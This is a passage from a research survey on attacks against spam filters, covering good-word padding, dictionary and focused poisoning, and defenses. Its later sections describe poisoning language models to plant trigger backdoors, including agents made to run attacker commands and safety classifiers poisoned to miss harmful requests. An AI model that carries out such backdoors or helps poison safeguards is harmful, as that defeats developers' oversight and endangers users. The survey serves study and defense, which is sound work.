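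This is strong evidence that a filter can unlearn a known list of good words, and it took only 5,000 new messages. It is weaker evidence about a continuing contest, because the attacker never searched for new words after the filter changed. Lowd and Meek wrote that they "assume (and hope!)" that filters can be retrained faster than spammers can find new lists, and they called the experiment preliminary. They reported only the change in blocked spam, not whether retraining on padded messages made the filter block more legitimate mail, a question Wittel and Wu had already raised. Spammers can also cause a filter to block legitimate mail deliberately, by poisoning its training data.

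A filter can also be built to ignore good words. In *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018) trained maximum entropy filters on two public collections and gave the attacker full knowledge of the weights. Adding seven words got every spam message past one filter, and four were enough for the other. The researchers then trained versions in which a word could count towards spam but never against it. Adding good words no longer helped, so a spammer had to remove or change the suspicious ones.

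The defense lowered accuracy on ordinary mail from 96.5% to 82.6% on the first collection and from 99.7% to 93.6% on the second. On the first collection, the share of blocked messages that were legitimate rose from 2.6% to 8.8%. Retraining barely reduced the accuracy of Lowd and Meek's filters by comparison, but it has to be done repeatedly.

### Senders, budgets and readers

In all of these experiments, the attacker faced a single filter and the defender did not track who sent the messages. A real provider could notice thousands of nearly identical test messages from one address and block the sender regardless of their wording.

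*PhishSigma++* (Shang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) suggests how much a test can miss when it looks only at words. Its detector for phishing (emails that trick people into giving away passwords or money) checks whether parts of a message fit together, such as whether a link leads where it appears to lead and whether the sender's address belongs to the company named in the text. The researchers measured performance by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a detector misses malicious emails or blocks harmless ones. When they padded the emails with good words, a Bayesian word filter scored 0.02, while the new detector scored 0.96, almost the same as without padding. However, the attacker did not adapt to the new detector. Most of the harmless emails also came from the archives of one company, Enron, while the phishing emails came from other collections, so the detector may have learned some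 differences between the collections.

The attackers in these experiments also had no budget to stay within. Lowd and Meek thought it reasonable to send 100,000 test messages to get 10 million spams through, or one test for every hundred deliveries, but thought that even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protected only 1,000 accounts. Graham-Cumming's attack used 10,000 messages to reach one person. Lowd and Meek were judging what a spammer would be willing to spend, and nobody in the experiments had to spend it. The experiments also did not measure how many readers would still respond to an advertisement with 100 unrelated words attached.

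### Newer classifiers

Later filters use neural networks, which can take word order and context into account. In *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters*, Hotoğlu, Sen and Can (2025) trained six such filters on three public collections, the newest from 2007. On the Enron collection, all six were between 97% and 99% accurate before the attacks.

The most damaging word-level change was to replace the most informative words with a token that the filter did not recognise. This cut the accuracy of one neural network, an LSTM, from 98.56% to 55.38%, while another, a CNN, fell only to 88.82%. The test mail was split about evenly between spam and legitimate messages, so a filter that gave every message the same label would have scored about 50%. Replacing words with synonyms lowered the accuracy of each of the six filters by at most about four percentage points. The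 LSTM did so badly partly because the attackers had used an LSTM to choose the words. Hotoğlu and colleagues admit that they could not easily check whether an altered spam still worked as spam.

They then had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, write 500 spam and 500 legitimate emails. Five of the filters classified only 32% to 46% of these emails correctly, while DistilBERT, which had learned from a large body of general text before its spam training, reached 71%. Because half the emails were legitimate, a score below 50% means that a filter misjudged some emails of both kinds, including legitimate ones that nobody was trying to disguise. The age of the training mail may therefore explain much of the failure. *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025) also cites an experiment on filters in commercial use, in which rephrasing by a language model substantially reduced detection by Gmail's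 filter, SpamAssassin and Proofpoint.

Attackers may not need feedback from the filter they want to beat if they can practise on another one. Tang and Li (2025), in *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection*, found good words by attacking a simple classifier of their own, then used them against filters built on the language models GPT-2 and BERT. When they put the words after the first sentence, the filters missed between 27% and 53% of the spam, compared with 0% to 11% without the attack. The words had much less effect at the end of the message. Putting them at the very beginning got every spam message through, but these filters read only the first 32 tokens (words or pieces of words), so the added words may have pushed the advertisement past that limit. The practice classifier was also trained on the same collection of mail as the target filters,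 an advantage that a real spammer might not have.

Retraining has limits against these newer attacks too. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (Salman, Islam and colleagues, 2026) tested text-message filters that people use, sending the messages from a new SIM card so that the sender had no history. Every filter missed more than 5% of the spam, and all were vulnerable to altered messages. The researchers then trained their own filters on some kinds of alteration and tested them on others. The protection carried over almost completely to similar alterations, but much less to different ones, such as replacing letters with lookalikes from another alphabet.

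The researchers' best defence combined several models and blocked a message even if only a minority of them classified it as spam. This caught more altered messages but also blocked more legitimate ones, so the researchers advise against the strictest settings for traffic such as bank messages and one-time passcodes.

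## Experiments on poisoning spam filters and language models

Retraining on padded spam allowed Lowd and Meek's filters to recover, but retraining a filter on incoming mail also gives attackers a chance to poison it. Since 2004, researchers have measured how much damage poisoning can do to spam filters, and more recently they have tried poisoning language models.

### How poisoned mail changes a word's score

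SpamBayes, the filter that padding defeated in Wittel and Wu's test, gives every word a score from 0 (typical of legitimate mail) to 1 (typical of spam). In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, set out the formula and showed how to abuse it. If the training mail contains S spam and H ham messages, and s of the spam and h of the ham contain the word, then:

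raw score = (H × s) ÷ (H × s + S × h)

Suppose the training mail has 5,000 spam and 5,000 ham messages, and the name of a supplier appears in 20 of the ham and none of the spam. Its raw score is 0. An attacker then sends 101 spam messages that contain the name, and the filter's owner adds them to the training mail. There are now 5,101 spam messages, and the score becomes:

(5,000 × 101) ÷ (5,000 × 101 + 5,101 × 20) = 505,000 ÷ 607,020 ≈ 0.83

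SpamBayes also pulls the scores of rare words towards a default value, so that one or two messages cannot determine them. If n messages contain the word, the final score is (k × default + n × raw score) ÷ (k + n), where k sets how strong the pull is. With k = 1 and a default of 0.5, the score of the supplier's name still rises from 0.02 to 0.83, so the adjustment gives almost no protection here.

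The same 101 messages barely affect common words. The score of a word that appears in 2,000 ham and 500 spam messages would rise only from 0.20 to 0.23. Poisoning does the most damage to names and technical terms, the words Graham expected to make each person's filter hard to beat.

SpamBayes scores a message by combining the scores of up to 150 of its words, choosing those furthest from 0.5. It delivers the message as ham if the combined score is 0.15 or less, marks it as spam if the score is above 0.9, and marks it as "unsure" in between. An attacker therefore has to change the scores of many words to get a message blocked.

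### Making a filter block legitimate mail

Nelson and colleagues imagined an organisation that retrains SpamBayes about once a week on all the mail its staff receive. They let the attacker write any message body but gave the attacker little control over the headers. They also assumed that the attacker's messages were always correctly labelled as spam for training. The attacker therefore cannot train the filter to accept spam, but can train it to treat innocent words as signs of spam.

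A spammer might do this so that users turn off a filter that hides their real mail. A company bidding for a contract might do it to stop a rival's bid from arriving.

The researchers tested a dictionary attack, in which each message contains tens of thousands of words. They started with 10,000 messages, half of them spam, from a public collection. They then added 101 attack messages, about 1% of the total, each containing the 90,000 most frequent words from Usenet discussion groups. With these messages added, SpamBayes misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. An ordinary English dictionary of 98,568 words did less damage because it lacked the slang and misspellings that people use in email.

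The 1% figure understates the attack's size. Nelson and colleagues pointed out that attack messages making up 2% of the mail contained over six times as many words as all the original mail. In *interesting paper*, a post to the SpamBayes mailing list, Mason (2008) wondered how big the messages had to be and suggested limiting how many words the filter learns from each one.

The formula suggests that limiting the number of words SpamBayes learns from each message would help a lot. With a limit of 500, an attacker would need 18,180 messages to include each of the 90,000 words 101 times. The extra messages would also raise S, so the score for the supplier's name would reach only about 0.52, close to neutral.

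An experiment with attack messages of normal length supports the same conclusion. In *A Mixture Model Based Defense for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Miller, Hu and colleagues (2018) made each attack message as long as a real spam and filled it with words in the proportions found in legitimate mail. Their ordinary naive Bayes filter, trained on 7,977 real spams, began to lose accuracy rapidly only after about 20,000 attack messages. The numbers are not directly comparable with those for SpamBayes, which is a different filter, but an attack of 20,000 messages would be much easier to notice than one of 101.

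An attacker who wants to block one particular email needs far fewer words. To test this focused attack, Nelson and colleagues targeted 20 legitimate emails and added 300 attack messages to a mailbox of 5,000. When the attacker correctly guessed 30% of each target's words, SpamBayes changed its classification of 60% of the targets. Guessing a minority of the words was enough because the scores of the guessed words rose a lot, while the scores of the others fell only slightly.

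An attack could change an email's classification without blocking it. In a later test by the same group, which Barreno and colleagues reported in 2010, an attacker who guessed 30% of the words got 5% of the target emails labelled as spam and 65% labelled as unsure. An attacker who knew every word got 86% labelled as spam. The harm from an "unsure" label depends on whether the recipient's email program moves such messages out of the inbox.

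### Testing messages before learning from them

Nelson and colleagues proposed a defence called Reject On Negative Impact, or RONI, which checks each new message before the filter learns from it. The defender trains one small filter on 20 labelled messages and another on the same 20 plus the new message. Both then classify 50 other labelled messages. The defender repeats this five times with different samples and discards the new message if it causes substantially more mistakes on average.

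In a small test, RONI caught every dictionary attack message and rejected none of 120 ordinary spams. On average, each attack message made the small filter stop recognising at least 6.8 legitimate messages, while each ordinary spam made it stop recognising at most 4.4.

RONI could not distinguish focused attack messages from ordinary spam because focused attacks target mail that has not arrived yet. For example, a message full of a rival bidder's product names is meant to block the rival's future bid, and it does little harm to the filter's performance on old mail.

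Barreno and colleagues repeated the test with mailboxes of about 1,000 messages, of which 1% were attack messages. The table shows the results for legitimate mail.

| Words in each attack message | Delivered | Unsure | Blocked as spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 97% | 2.5% | 0.0% |
| English dictionary | 66% | 23% | 12% |
| Frequent Usenet words | 47% | 29% | 24% |
| Every possible word | 4.6% | 12% | 83% |
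| Any of these attacks, with RONI | 95% | 4.6% | 0.3% |

RONI again removed every dictionary attack message. It removed only 7% of focused attack messages when the attacker guessed a tenth of the target's words, and 25% when the attacker knew them all. In the latter case, SpamBayes still labelled 66% of the targets as spam.

RONI had drawbacks even when nobody was attacking. It rejected about 3% of harmless training messages and made training roughly a hundred times slower, although the researchers had not tried to make it efficient. They also warned that it might reject the first examples of a new kind of spam because these differ from the spam the filter was trained on. This could slow the retraining that helps a filter keep up with spammers.

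RONI also needs clean, labelled mail to test against. Miller and colleagues developed a method that works without it. The method allows for two kinds of spam in the training data, sorts the messages into those two groups, and discards the group that mostly looks like legitimate mail. When the poison arrived during retraining, their filter stayed about 90% accurate with 100,000 attack messages. When the poison was present from the start, the method did much better than an ordinary filter against large attacks but about the same against small ones. It does not yet handle an attacker who poisons the spam and the legitimate mail at the same time.

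### Whether spammers could use poisoning

Some earlier experiments found weaker effects. Graham-Cumming describes a 2004 test in which Stern, Mason and Shepherd added common English words to the spam used to train and test a filter. The share of blocked messages that were spam fell from 84% to 67% in one trial and from 94% to 84% in another. In the first trial, the legitimate share therefore roughly doubled, from 16% to 33%. Stern and colleagues suggested ignoring common words, or treating as neutral any word an attacker could easily guess.

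In 2006, Graham-Cumming tried to get spam delivered by poisoning a filter's memory with so many different words that each real spam word would count for less. He sent the filter spams that each contained a single made-up eight-letter word. The filter classified them as spam from their headers and automatically trained itself on them.

Before the attack, the filter caught 99.8% of the 3,417 real spams in the researcher's own mail, missing about seven. After the attacker sent 341,700 one-word spams, 101 of the real spams got through. That was more than 3,000 extra messages for each real spam delivered, and the filter had become slightly better at recognising legitimate mail. Deleting rare words from the filter's memory, or not training it on its own classifications, would have stopped the attack. The researcher concluded that poisoning was real but "either impractical or defeatable".

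That was two years before the dictionary attack, which needed only 101 messages. His verdict still fits what spammers were doing at the time. Mason, who co-wrote the 2004 study, reported in 2008 that he had not seen spammers use such attacks in the four years since. One likely reason is that a spammer who persuades people to turn off their filters does all the work but shares the benefit with every other spammer. A focused attack more clearly benefits whoever wants an email to disappear, and is also the attack RONI mostly misses.

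### A fixed number of poisoned documents

Developers pretrain a language model on a very large collection of text, mostly from the web, then post-train it on much smaller sets of examples and ratings. Post-training includes refusal training. Most poisoning research on these models concerns backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. Ordinary testing is therefore unlikely to reveal them.

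Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control some percentage of the pretraining text, such as 0.1%, which for a large model would be a huge amount of writing. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this assumption by training 72 models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and the larger ones were trained on proportionally more text. The researchers mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to make the model write gibberish whenever its input contained a trigger.

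The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. Those 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text for the largest model, which had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they taught an existing model to switch from English to German, and when they used fine-tuning (further training on examples) to make a model obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Raising the amount of clean fine-tuning data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

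In the spam experiments, by contrast, more clean mail does dilute the poison if the targeted word also appears in legitimate mail. If the mailbox in the earlier example were ten times larger and the supplier's name appeared in 200 legitimate messages, the same 101 poisoned spams would raise its score only to 0.34. But a word that never appears in legitimate mail has a raw score of 1 regardless of the amount of clean mail, and its final score depends only on the number of poisoned messages. A backdoor trigger resembles such a word because the clean text contains no examples of it to outweigh the poisoned ones. The comparison is loose, since language models do not keep a score for each word. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive training updates on poisoned text to learn the behaviour.

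General damage to a model seems to depend on the share of its training text that is poisoned. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted part of the pretraining text and found that models became worse at predicting clean text, with the added loss growing roughly as a power of the corrupted fraction. An attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything would therefore have to supply more poison as training sets grow, but one who wants only a narrow response to a trigger might not.

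### More harmful behaviours and post-training

Souly and colleagues did not test whether their pretraining backdoors would survive post-training, and found that further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that producing gibberish is much simpler than stealing data, and that the largest model tested was far smaller than the leading models. It concludes that the result makes such attacks more plausible but does not show that 250 documents could plant a complex behaviour in a frontier model.

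Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a backdoor meant to cause a more dangerous behaviour, making an agent run a command of the attacker's choice. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on partly poisoned text, then used only clean data to train them as agents that run commands on a computer. They tried each test request 32 times and counted the attack as successful if the agent issued the command at least once.

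When 0.1% of the pretraining text was poisoned, the attack succeeded on 92.7% of requests for the largest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 13.1% for the smallest. With a different kind of trigger, it succeeded on only 10.5% of requests for the largest model. The agents almost never issued the command when the trigger was absent, and they scored as well as clean models on ordinary tests, so the developer would not have detected the attack from those tests.

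A poisoning rate of 0.1% meant about 500,000 documents. With 2,500 documents, ten times as many as Souly and colleagues had needed, the attack succeeded on 1.4% of requests. This suggests that 250 documents are not enough for every behaviour, but it is weak evidence about the minimum because it comes from a single training run with the less effective trigger. Hu and colleagues trained all their models on the same amount of text, so the result does not contradict the idea that the number of documents matters more than their share.

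Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, found a less durable effect. They poisoned pretraining text to make models favour one company over a competitor, without a trigger. The poison made a model with 1.3 billion parameters prefer the chosen company 19 percentage points more often, but only 2.6 points remained after clean fine-tuning. Larger models kept less of the effect than smaller ones, the opposite of what Hu and colleagues found for backdoors. Perhaps fine-tuning corrects a general bias because its examples resemble the questions that reveal the bias, but leaves a backdoor intact because none of its examples contain the trigger. Neither group tested this explanation.

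If developers cannot rely on post-training to remove a backdoor, they need some protection outside the model. Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's commands before they run, for example by using a classifier or asking a person to approve risky ones. An output filter can check commands without knowing the trigger, as long as it recognises the harmful command.

### Who can reach the training data

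The danger also depends on who can put examples into the training set. Anyone can send email, and users of a shared service can mark messages as spam or not spam, which is how attackers later tried to skew Gmail's filter.

Anyone can also publish text on the web, but much of it never reaches a language model. Graf and colleagues estimated how often text planted in the comments of a randomly chosen web page would end up in training data. Only 3.4% of pages had comments, and the software lost much of the text on those pages when it extracted text or filtered out low-quality pages. The overall chance was 0.13%, so an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the data. The estimate comes from simulations of one public data pipeline, and companies may filter differently. Rewriting the text with another model before training removed gibberish poison but preserved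 about two-thirds of the false claims. Other routes can be cheap. According to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), an attacker could poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned images, for about $60.

Fewer people can reach the data used in post-training. Developers often pay outside contractors to write examples or rate answers, and an attacker would have to become one of them or influence their work. Souly and colleagues say there has been less research on how practical this is than on how practical it is to poison the web. They cite a 2023 study by Rando and Tramèr, who poisoned human preference ratings to create a trigger that makes a model comply with harmful requests. They also cite work by Wan and colleagues, in which 100 poisoned examples made a model treat chosen phrases as negative.

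How exposed a safety classifier is to poisoning depends on how its developers update it. In a method called Rapid Response, developers collect jailbreaks that got past the classifier, use a language model to write variations on them, and retrain the classifier on the results. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) say in *Rapid Poison* that Anthropic has used this method in its safeguards. The method lets developers respond faster, but attackers write some of the training material.

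Huang and colleagues poisoned 1% of a training set of 6,000 examples. This took only 18 specially written jailbreaks because the language model generated more examples from each one. One poisoned classifier blocked 98% of harmless questions about professional law, and another blocked every multiple-choice question. A third blocked over 90% of harmless questions that mentioned ChatGPT, much as a focused attack makes a spam filter block a rival's bid. In a different version of the attack, the classifier missed up to 96% of harmful requests containing a trigger.

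These tests used a publicly available classifier, and a company with more training data or stricter checks might do better. Huang and colleagues screened the jailbreaks with another language model before using them, but it missed about 10% of the poisoned ones. When they generated the variations with a model trained to resist such manipulation, false positives on law questions fell from 98% to zero. However, the attackers had not adapted to that model, and the researchers expect better attacks to get past it.

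A developer can keep outsiders from poisoning a classifier by generating its training examples from written rules about what is harmful and harmless, as in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). Insiders can still poison it. Bowers, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers*, found that about 32 poisoned examples created a reliable backdoor whether the training set had 8,000 examples or 33,000. On an internal Anthropic classifier, 32 examples let through 67 of 100 harmful test inputs containing the backdoor's trigger, and 128 let through all of them. The poisoned versions did about as well as the clean one on Anthropic's fixed set of attacks, although human testers might have noticed a difference. Bowers and colleagues recommend restricting which employees can change the training data.

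| Training data | Who can add to it | Smallest amount of poison with a clear effect | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming email | Anyone who can send email | 101 very long messages added to 10,000 | Filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail |
| Web text for pretraining | Anyone who can publish or comment online | 250 documents | Model wrote gibberish after a trigger |
| Post-training examples and ratings | Contractors and staff | 100 examples | Model treated chosen phrases as negative |
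| Jailbreaks caught in use | Users who get past the classifier | 18 jailbreaks | Classifier blocked nearly all requests of a chosen kind, or missed most harmful ones with a trigger |
| Examples generated from written rules | Staff with access | About 32 examples | Classifier missed harmful requests with a trigger |

The amounts of poison are not directly comparable because the effects differ so much, and the experimenters did not always look for the smallest amount that would work. Repair is also much easier for some systems than for others. The owner of a spam filter can delete the bad messages and retrain on the remaining mail, while Graf and colleagues warn that removing poison from a language model's pretraining may require training it again from scratch. Rebuilding a safety classifier is a much smaller job, so its developer can realistically do it if someone discovers the poisoning.

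A classifier trained only on examples from written rules does not learn from new attacks on its own. Someone has to notice a jailbreak and add examples that cover it. Rapid Response would also be safer if someone reviewed every caught jailbreak by hand before retraining, but it would be slower, and speed is the reason for using it.

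## Deployed spam filters: how quickly each side adapted

Spammers facing a deployed filter keep changing their messages for as long as spam pays, whereas most attackers in laboratory experiments change theirs once and then stop. The evidence of how spammers and filters adapted to each other is patchy and comes mainly from engineers' essays, conference talks and collections of old spam.

### The first year of tricks

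In August 2003, a year after publishing *A Plan for Spam*, Graham reviewed what spammers had tried against filters like his. His filter still caught over 99.7% of his spam, and most attempts to hide suspicious words had made the spam easier to catch. In his mail, "Viagra" had a spam probability of 0.9848, or odds of about 65 to 1. The misspelling "V1agra" had 0.9998, or about 5,000 to 1, because legitimate senders almost never wrote it. A new misspelling therefore helped only the first few spammers who used it. Sending the advertisement as an image also failed, because the code that displays an image was a strong sign of spam.

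The spam that Graham's filter missed was mostly short, plain messages with a link. He found this encouraging, because the sales pitch had moved to a website and each extra step loses customers. He suggested that filters share lists of the sites that spam advertised. He thought spammers were likely to succeed only by rewriting the whole advertisement in neutral language. That was a lot of work for a spammer, and the software of the time couldn't do it; Graham wrote that "it would take AI to do that."

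Graham advocated these filters, and he had been seeing spam aimed at them for only a couple of months. *The Spam-Filtering Accuracy Plateau at 99.9% Accuracy* (Yerazunis, 2004) gives an early measure of how quickly spammers adapted. A company called Habeas licensed its copyrighted short poem to senders who followed its code of conduct, so the poem was a sign of legitimate mail. Spammers began copying it, and in one stream of test mail in December 2003, it became a strong sign of spam in less than a week.

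### Hotmail's labelled samples

Microsoft trained its first spam filter on mail that 20 users had labelled by hand, and did not update it for many months. In *Spam and the Ongoing Battle for the Inbox*, Goodman, Cormack and Heckerman (2007) recall that words such as "free" and "money" remained good indicators of spam for a long time. Once filters became common, spammers learned which words to avoid and which to add. By 2007, Microsoft was asking more than 100,000 Hotmail volunteers a day to label a message they had received, and it could train a new filter on more than a million messages in about an hour.

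These labels also let Microsoft measure what spammers were doing. Rounthwaite and colleagues at Microsoft describe a collection of over two million hand-labelled messages sent to Hotmail accounts between April and June 2003. Microsoft's Geoff Hulten compared two sets of Hotmail spam from about a year apart, according to notes on his talk published by Apache (2004), the foundation that maintains SpamAssassin. The average spam message contained 1.33 evasion tricks in 2003 and 1.73 in 2004. Disguised words appeared in up to 20% of spam in 2004. The share of spam with links to reputable websites, which spammers added to make messages look innocent, rose from zero to 10%. The note-taker saw these links as an attack on shared lists of sites advertised in spam, a defence that Graham had proposed the year before.

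Spammers dropped tricks that stopped working. In 2003, 5% of Hotmail spam wrote ordinary letters as numeric codes, which mail programs display as normal letters. Legitimate mail rarely uses these codes, so filters could easily detect the trick, and by 2004 its share had fallen to 0%. Over the same period, the share of spam that split words with invisible formatting rose from 7% to 15%. There are many ways to split a word, and some are hard to detect.

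The contest over images went through more rounds. Spammers put the advertisement in a picture stored on the web and surrounded it with innocent text. Many providers responded by blocking web images, so spammers put the picture inside the message. Providers then matched incoming pictures against known ones, and spammers altered each copy or cut it into pieces that the mail program reassembled. Graham had found image spam easy to catch in 2003, but Goodman and colleagues considered these randomised images especially difficult.

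Goodman and colleagues also report that some techniques worked well on years of old Hotmail data, but that spammers adapted within a week of deployment. Dalvi and colleagues' theory predicts this failure for a filter chosen by its score on past mail. However, when researchers tested old and new filters on old and new mail, the age of the mail made no material difference to the results. Goodman and colleagues could not tell whether spam was getting harder to catch or spammers were just rotating their tricks.

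### Tricks that died out and tricks that lasted

In 2006, Pu and Webb used SpamAssassin's rules to track individual spammers' tricks over time. Each rule tests for one feature of a message, such as a forged date, so the share of spam that matches it shows how common the feature is. They called a trick extinct if it fell to zero or nearly zero during the study, and co-existent if it lasted to the end. Of 495 tricks, 236 became extinct, 64 co-existed with the filters, and 195 fluctuated or mixed the two patterns.

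In *Spam Construction Trends*, Irwin and Friedman replicated Pu and Webb's study using 169,274 spams from 2003 to 2007. They classed 51% of tricks as extinct and 31% as co-existent. The extinct group included tricks that never appeared in the sample, so it overstates how many tricks spammers gave up. Irwin and Friedman also used a newer version of SpamAssassin and had to write their own definitions of the trends, because Pu and Webb had not published theirs in full.

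Neither study established that filters caused the extinctions. *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution* (Guerra, Guedes and colleagues, 2010) looked for a link by comparing the changes with the dates on which SpamAssassin added each rule. The researchers ran six versions of the filter, released between 2002 and 2009, on 2.2 million spams collected between 1998 and 2010. The table gives some of their results.

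| Feature of the spam | Year of the rule | Share of spam before the rule | Share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid Outlook message ID | 2003 | 23% | 1% |
| Subject line in capitals | 2002 | 13% | 1% |
| Formatted text with no plain-text version | 2003 | 28% | 18% |
| Illegal characters in the subject line | 2003 | 1% | 5% |
| Sending computer named like a home connection | 2004 | 1% | 7% |

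Spammers could easily stop writing in capitals, but they probably found it harder to hide the signs of a home connection, because many sent their mail through other people's infected computers. Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues recommended features of this second kind, which attackers can't easily change.

Some of the declines would have happened without the filter. Developers write rules for tricks that are common at the time, and a trick chosen near its peak will usually become rarer. But the drop was sharp after the January 2007 release, whose rules were the best of the six sets for more than 65% of the spam from 2006 and less than 30% of the spam from 2007. SpamAssassin is also open source, so spammers could test their messages against the new rules in private.

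Much of the spam hardly changed. In 2010, the newest rules were the best match for only 60% of spam, and about a fifth was of a familiar kind that even the older releases usually caught. Guerra and colleagues concluded that filters face many spammers at different stages of development, and that a filter built only for the newest tricks may stop catching old ones. They also cite Sullivan's 2004 analysis of 2,500 spams, in which constant features accounted for 70% of the variation and changing features for only 16%. Sullivan called the volatility of spam a myth. The two findings are compatible if most spammers rarely change anything and a minority adapt quickly.

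### Google's account in 2007

In *The War Against Spam*, Gmail engineers Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen wrote that spam as a whole evolved slowly, but the source and content of a dedicated campaign, such as a phishing attack on one bank's customers, could change every hour. A filter retrained once a week would miss most of such a campaign.

Google's quickest response was to track senders' reputations. The system counted how much spam and legitimate mail each internet address and domain had sent, using both automatic verdicts and users' clicks on "Report Spam" and "Not Spam". It updated these counts as mail arrived and immediately labelled messages from sources with very low reputations as spam. It also passed the reputation score to its other parts, which included hand-written rules, learned rules and a method for grouping similar messages.

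Users' labels were harder to learn from than Hotmail's random samples, because many people rarely or never clicked the buttons. Suppose 1,000 copies of a new spam reach inboxes and 300 recipients report it. A system that treats unreported inbox mail as legitimate then trains on 700 copies labelled legitimate and 300 labelled spam, so it rates the message as probably legitimate. The problem was worse for blocked mail, because many users hardly ever opened their spam folders. Google used rules of thumb to choose its training messages, and the engineers recommended methods that also learn from unlabelled mail.

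Google could have sorted the spam folder by score, with the least certain cases at one end, to encourage users to correct the filter's mistakes. But spammers regularly tested their messages on Gmail accounts, and they could have used the order to see how close each message had come to the inbox. Lowd and Meek's attackers had needed thousands of tests when they learned only whether a message got through, and they would have learned more from each test if they had seen a score. Hiding the scores made attacks harder, but users also had more trouble finding legitimate mail that had been blocked.

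Taylor and colleagues called spam filtering a success of machine learning but acknowledged that Google still had trouble responding quickly to new campaigns. They gave no error rates or response times.

### Attempts to poison Gmail's filter

When a provider trains its spam filter on users' reports, spammers can influence the filter by submitting false ones. Elie Bursztein, who worked on Google's defences against abuse, wrote in *Attacks against machine learning* (2018) that some of the most advanced spam groups regularly reported huge amounts of spam as "not spam" to shift the boundary that the classifier learned. Google saw at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018.

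Unlike the attackers in Nelson and colleagues' experiments, these groups could supply false labels and so try to get spam delivered.

Bursztein recommends limiting how many training examples each user can contribute, or giving less weight to each additional report from the same user. If 100 accounts each send 1,000 false reports, a limit of ten per account reduces their contribution from 100,000 examples to 1,000. The attackers would then need 10,000 accounts to contribute 100,000 examples. Bursztein notes that criminals routinely buy and sell accounts, so the limit makes the attack more expensive but does not prevent it.

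He also recommends a trial run, or dark launch, in which a new classifier processes live mail but its verdicts have no effect. Engineers compare these verdicts with those of the current classifier and investigate large differences. Finally, the new classifier must correctly classify a fixed "golden" set of known attacks and normal messages before it goes into use. This should reveal broad damage but, like the laboratory defence RONI, could miss poison aimed at a kind of mail that is not in the set.

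Bursztein gives no figure for how much spam got through because of the four attempts. Spammers did try to poison a major filter, which Mason had not seen them do by 2008, but the attempts are weak evidence of how well the defences worked.

Checks of this kind take time, and attacks on Gmail came in sudden bursts. Bursztein (2016) reports in *In-depth analysis of the lessons we learned while protecting gmail users* that it was not uncommon for attacks to increase 40-fold from one day to the next. Gmail therefore also had an emergency system for blocking content that had got past everything else. When Google discovered that attackers were using Windows shortcut files to run harmful commands, it used this system to block all such attachments rather than wait for a classifier to learn to tell good ones from bad. Gmail could also add a red warning to delivered mail after discovering that a link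 led to a phishing page.

### Neural classifiers and altered spelling

By 2018, Gmail combined a large linear classifier with a neural network, the reputation system and other methods that Google kept secret. To classify a message, a neural network needs a component that turns the text into numbers. If that component relies on a list of known words, it may not recognise a word with a swapped letter, an invisible character or a lookalike letter from another alphabet.

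Google (2023) replaced this component in Gmail with RETVec, which encodes a word's characters and is trained on altered text, so that a misspelled word gets numbers similar to those of the original. RETVec can therefore handle a misspelling the first time it appears, whereas Graham's filter could learn about "V1agra" only from messages that contained it. Google reported that the change improved the spam detection rate by 38% over the baseline, reduced false positives by 19.4%, and cut the classifier's use of Google's specialised chips by 83%.

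The 38% is hard to interpret because Google says Gmail blocks 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, as Hotoğlu and colleagues report, and a filter that blocks that much cannot catch 38% more. The 38% may describe the text classifier alone, or the reduction in missed spam. Either way, Google was still finding large improvements in one layer after more than a decade of work on Gmail.

### Spam written by language models

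Spammers now have the AI that Graham said they would need. In *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails*, Hao, Tran and colleagues (2025) studied hundreds of thousands of malicious emails supplied by the security company Barracuda. They calibrated their detection methods on emails sent before ChatGPT was released, which were almost certainly written by people. They estimated that by April 2025 language models were writing at least 51% of the spam and 14% of the emails that impersonated colleagues or business partners to defraud a company. Attackers used the models to polish their writing and to produce many versions of the same message.

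Barracuda had already caught all these emails, so the study cannot measure how many others got through. Shein (2025) reports in *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam* that Asaf Cidon, a co-author of the study, did not think machine-written spam was a cause for worry as long as it remained text-based.

Tests of particular filters have produced very different results. In *Investigating the Effectiveness of Bayesian Spam Filters in Detecting LLM-modified Spam Mails*, Josten and Weis (2024) used a language model to rewrite spam. SpamAssassin let through up to 73.7% of the rewritten messages, compared with 0.4% when the researchers only replaced words. Rewriting cost 0.17 cents per email, or $1,700 for a million different messages.

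Gmail's filter did better in a test by Afane, Wei and colleagues, reported in *Next-Generation Phishing* (2024). It correctly classified 96.8% of the 600 phishing and 600 legitimate emails sent to test accounts. After a language model rewrote the phishing emails, accuracy fell to 94.3% with one set of instructions and 88.0% with another. The legitimate emails stayed the same, so the fall to 88.0% means that about 106 more of the 600 phishing emails (nearly 18%) got through.

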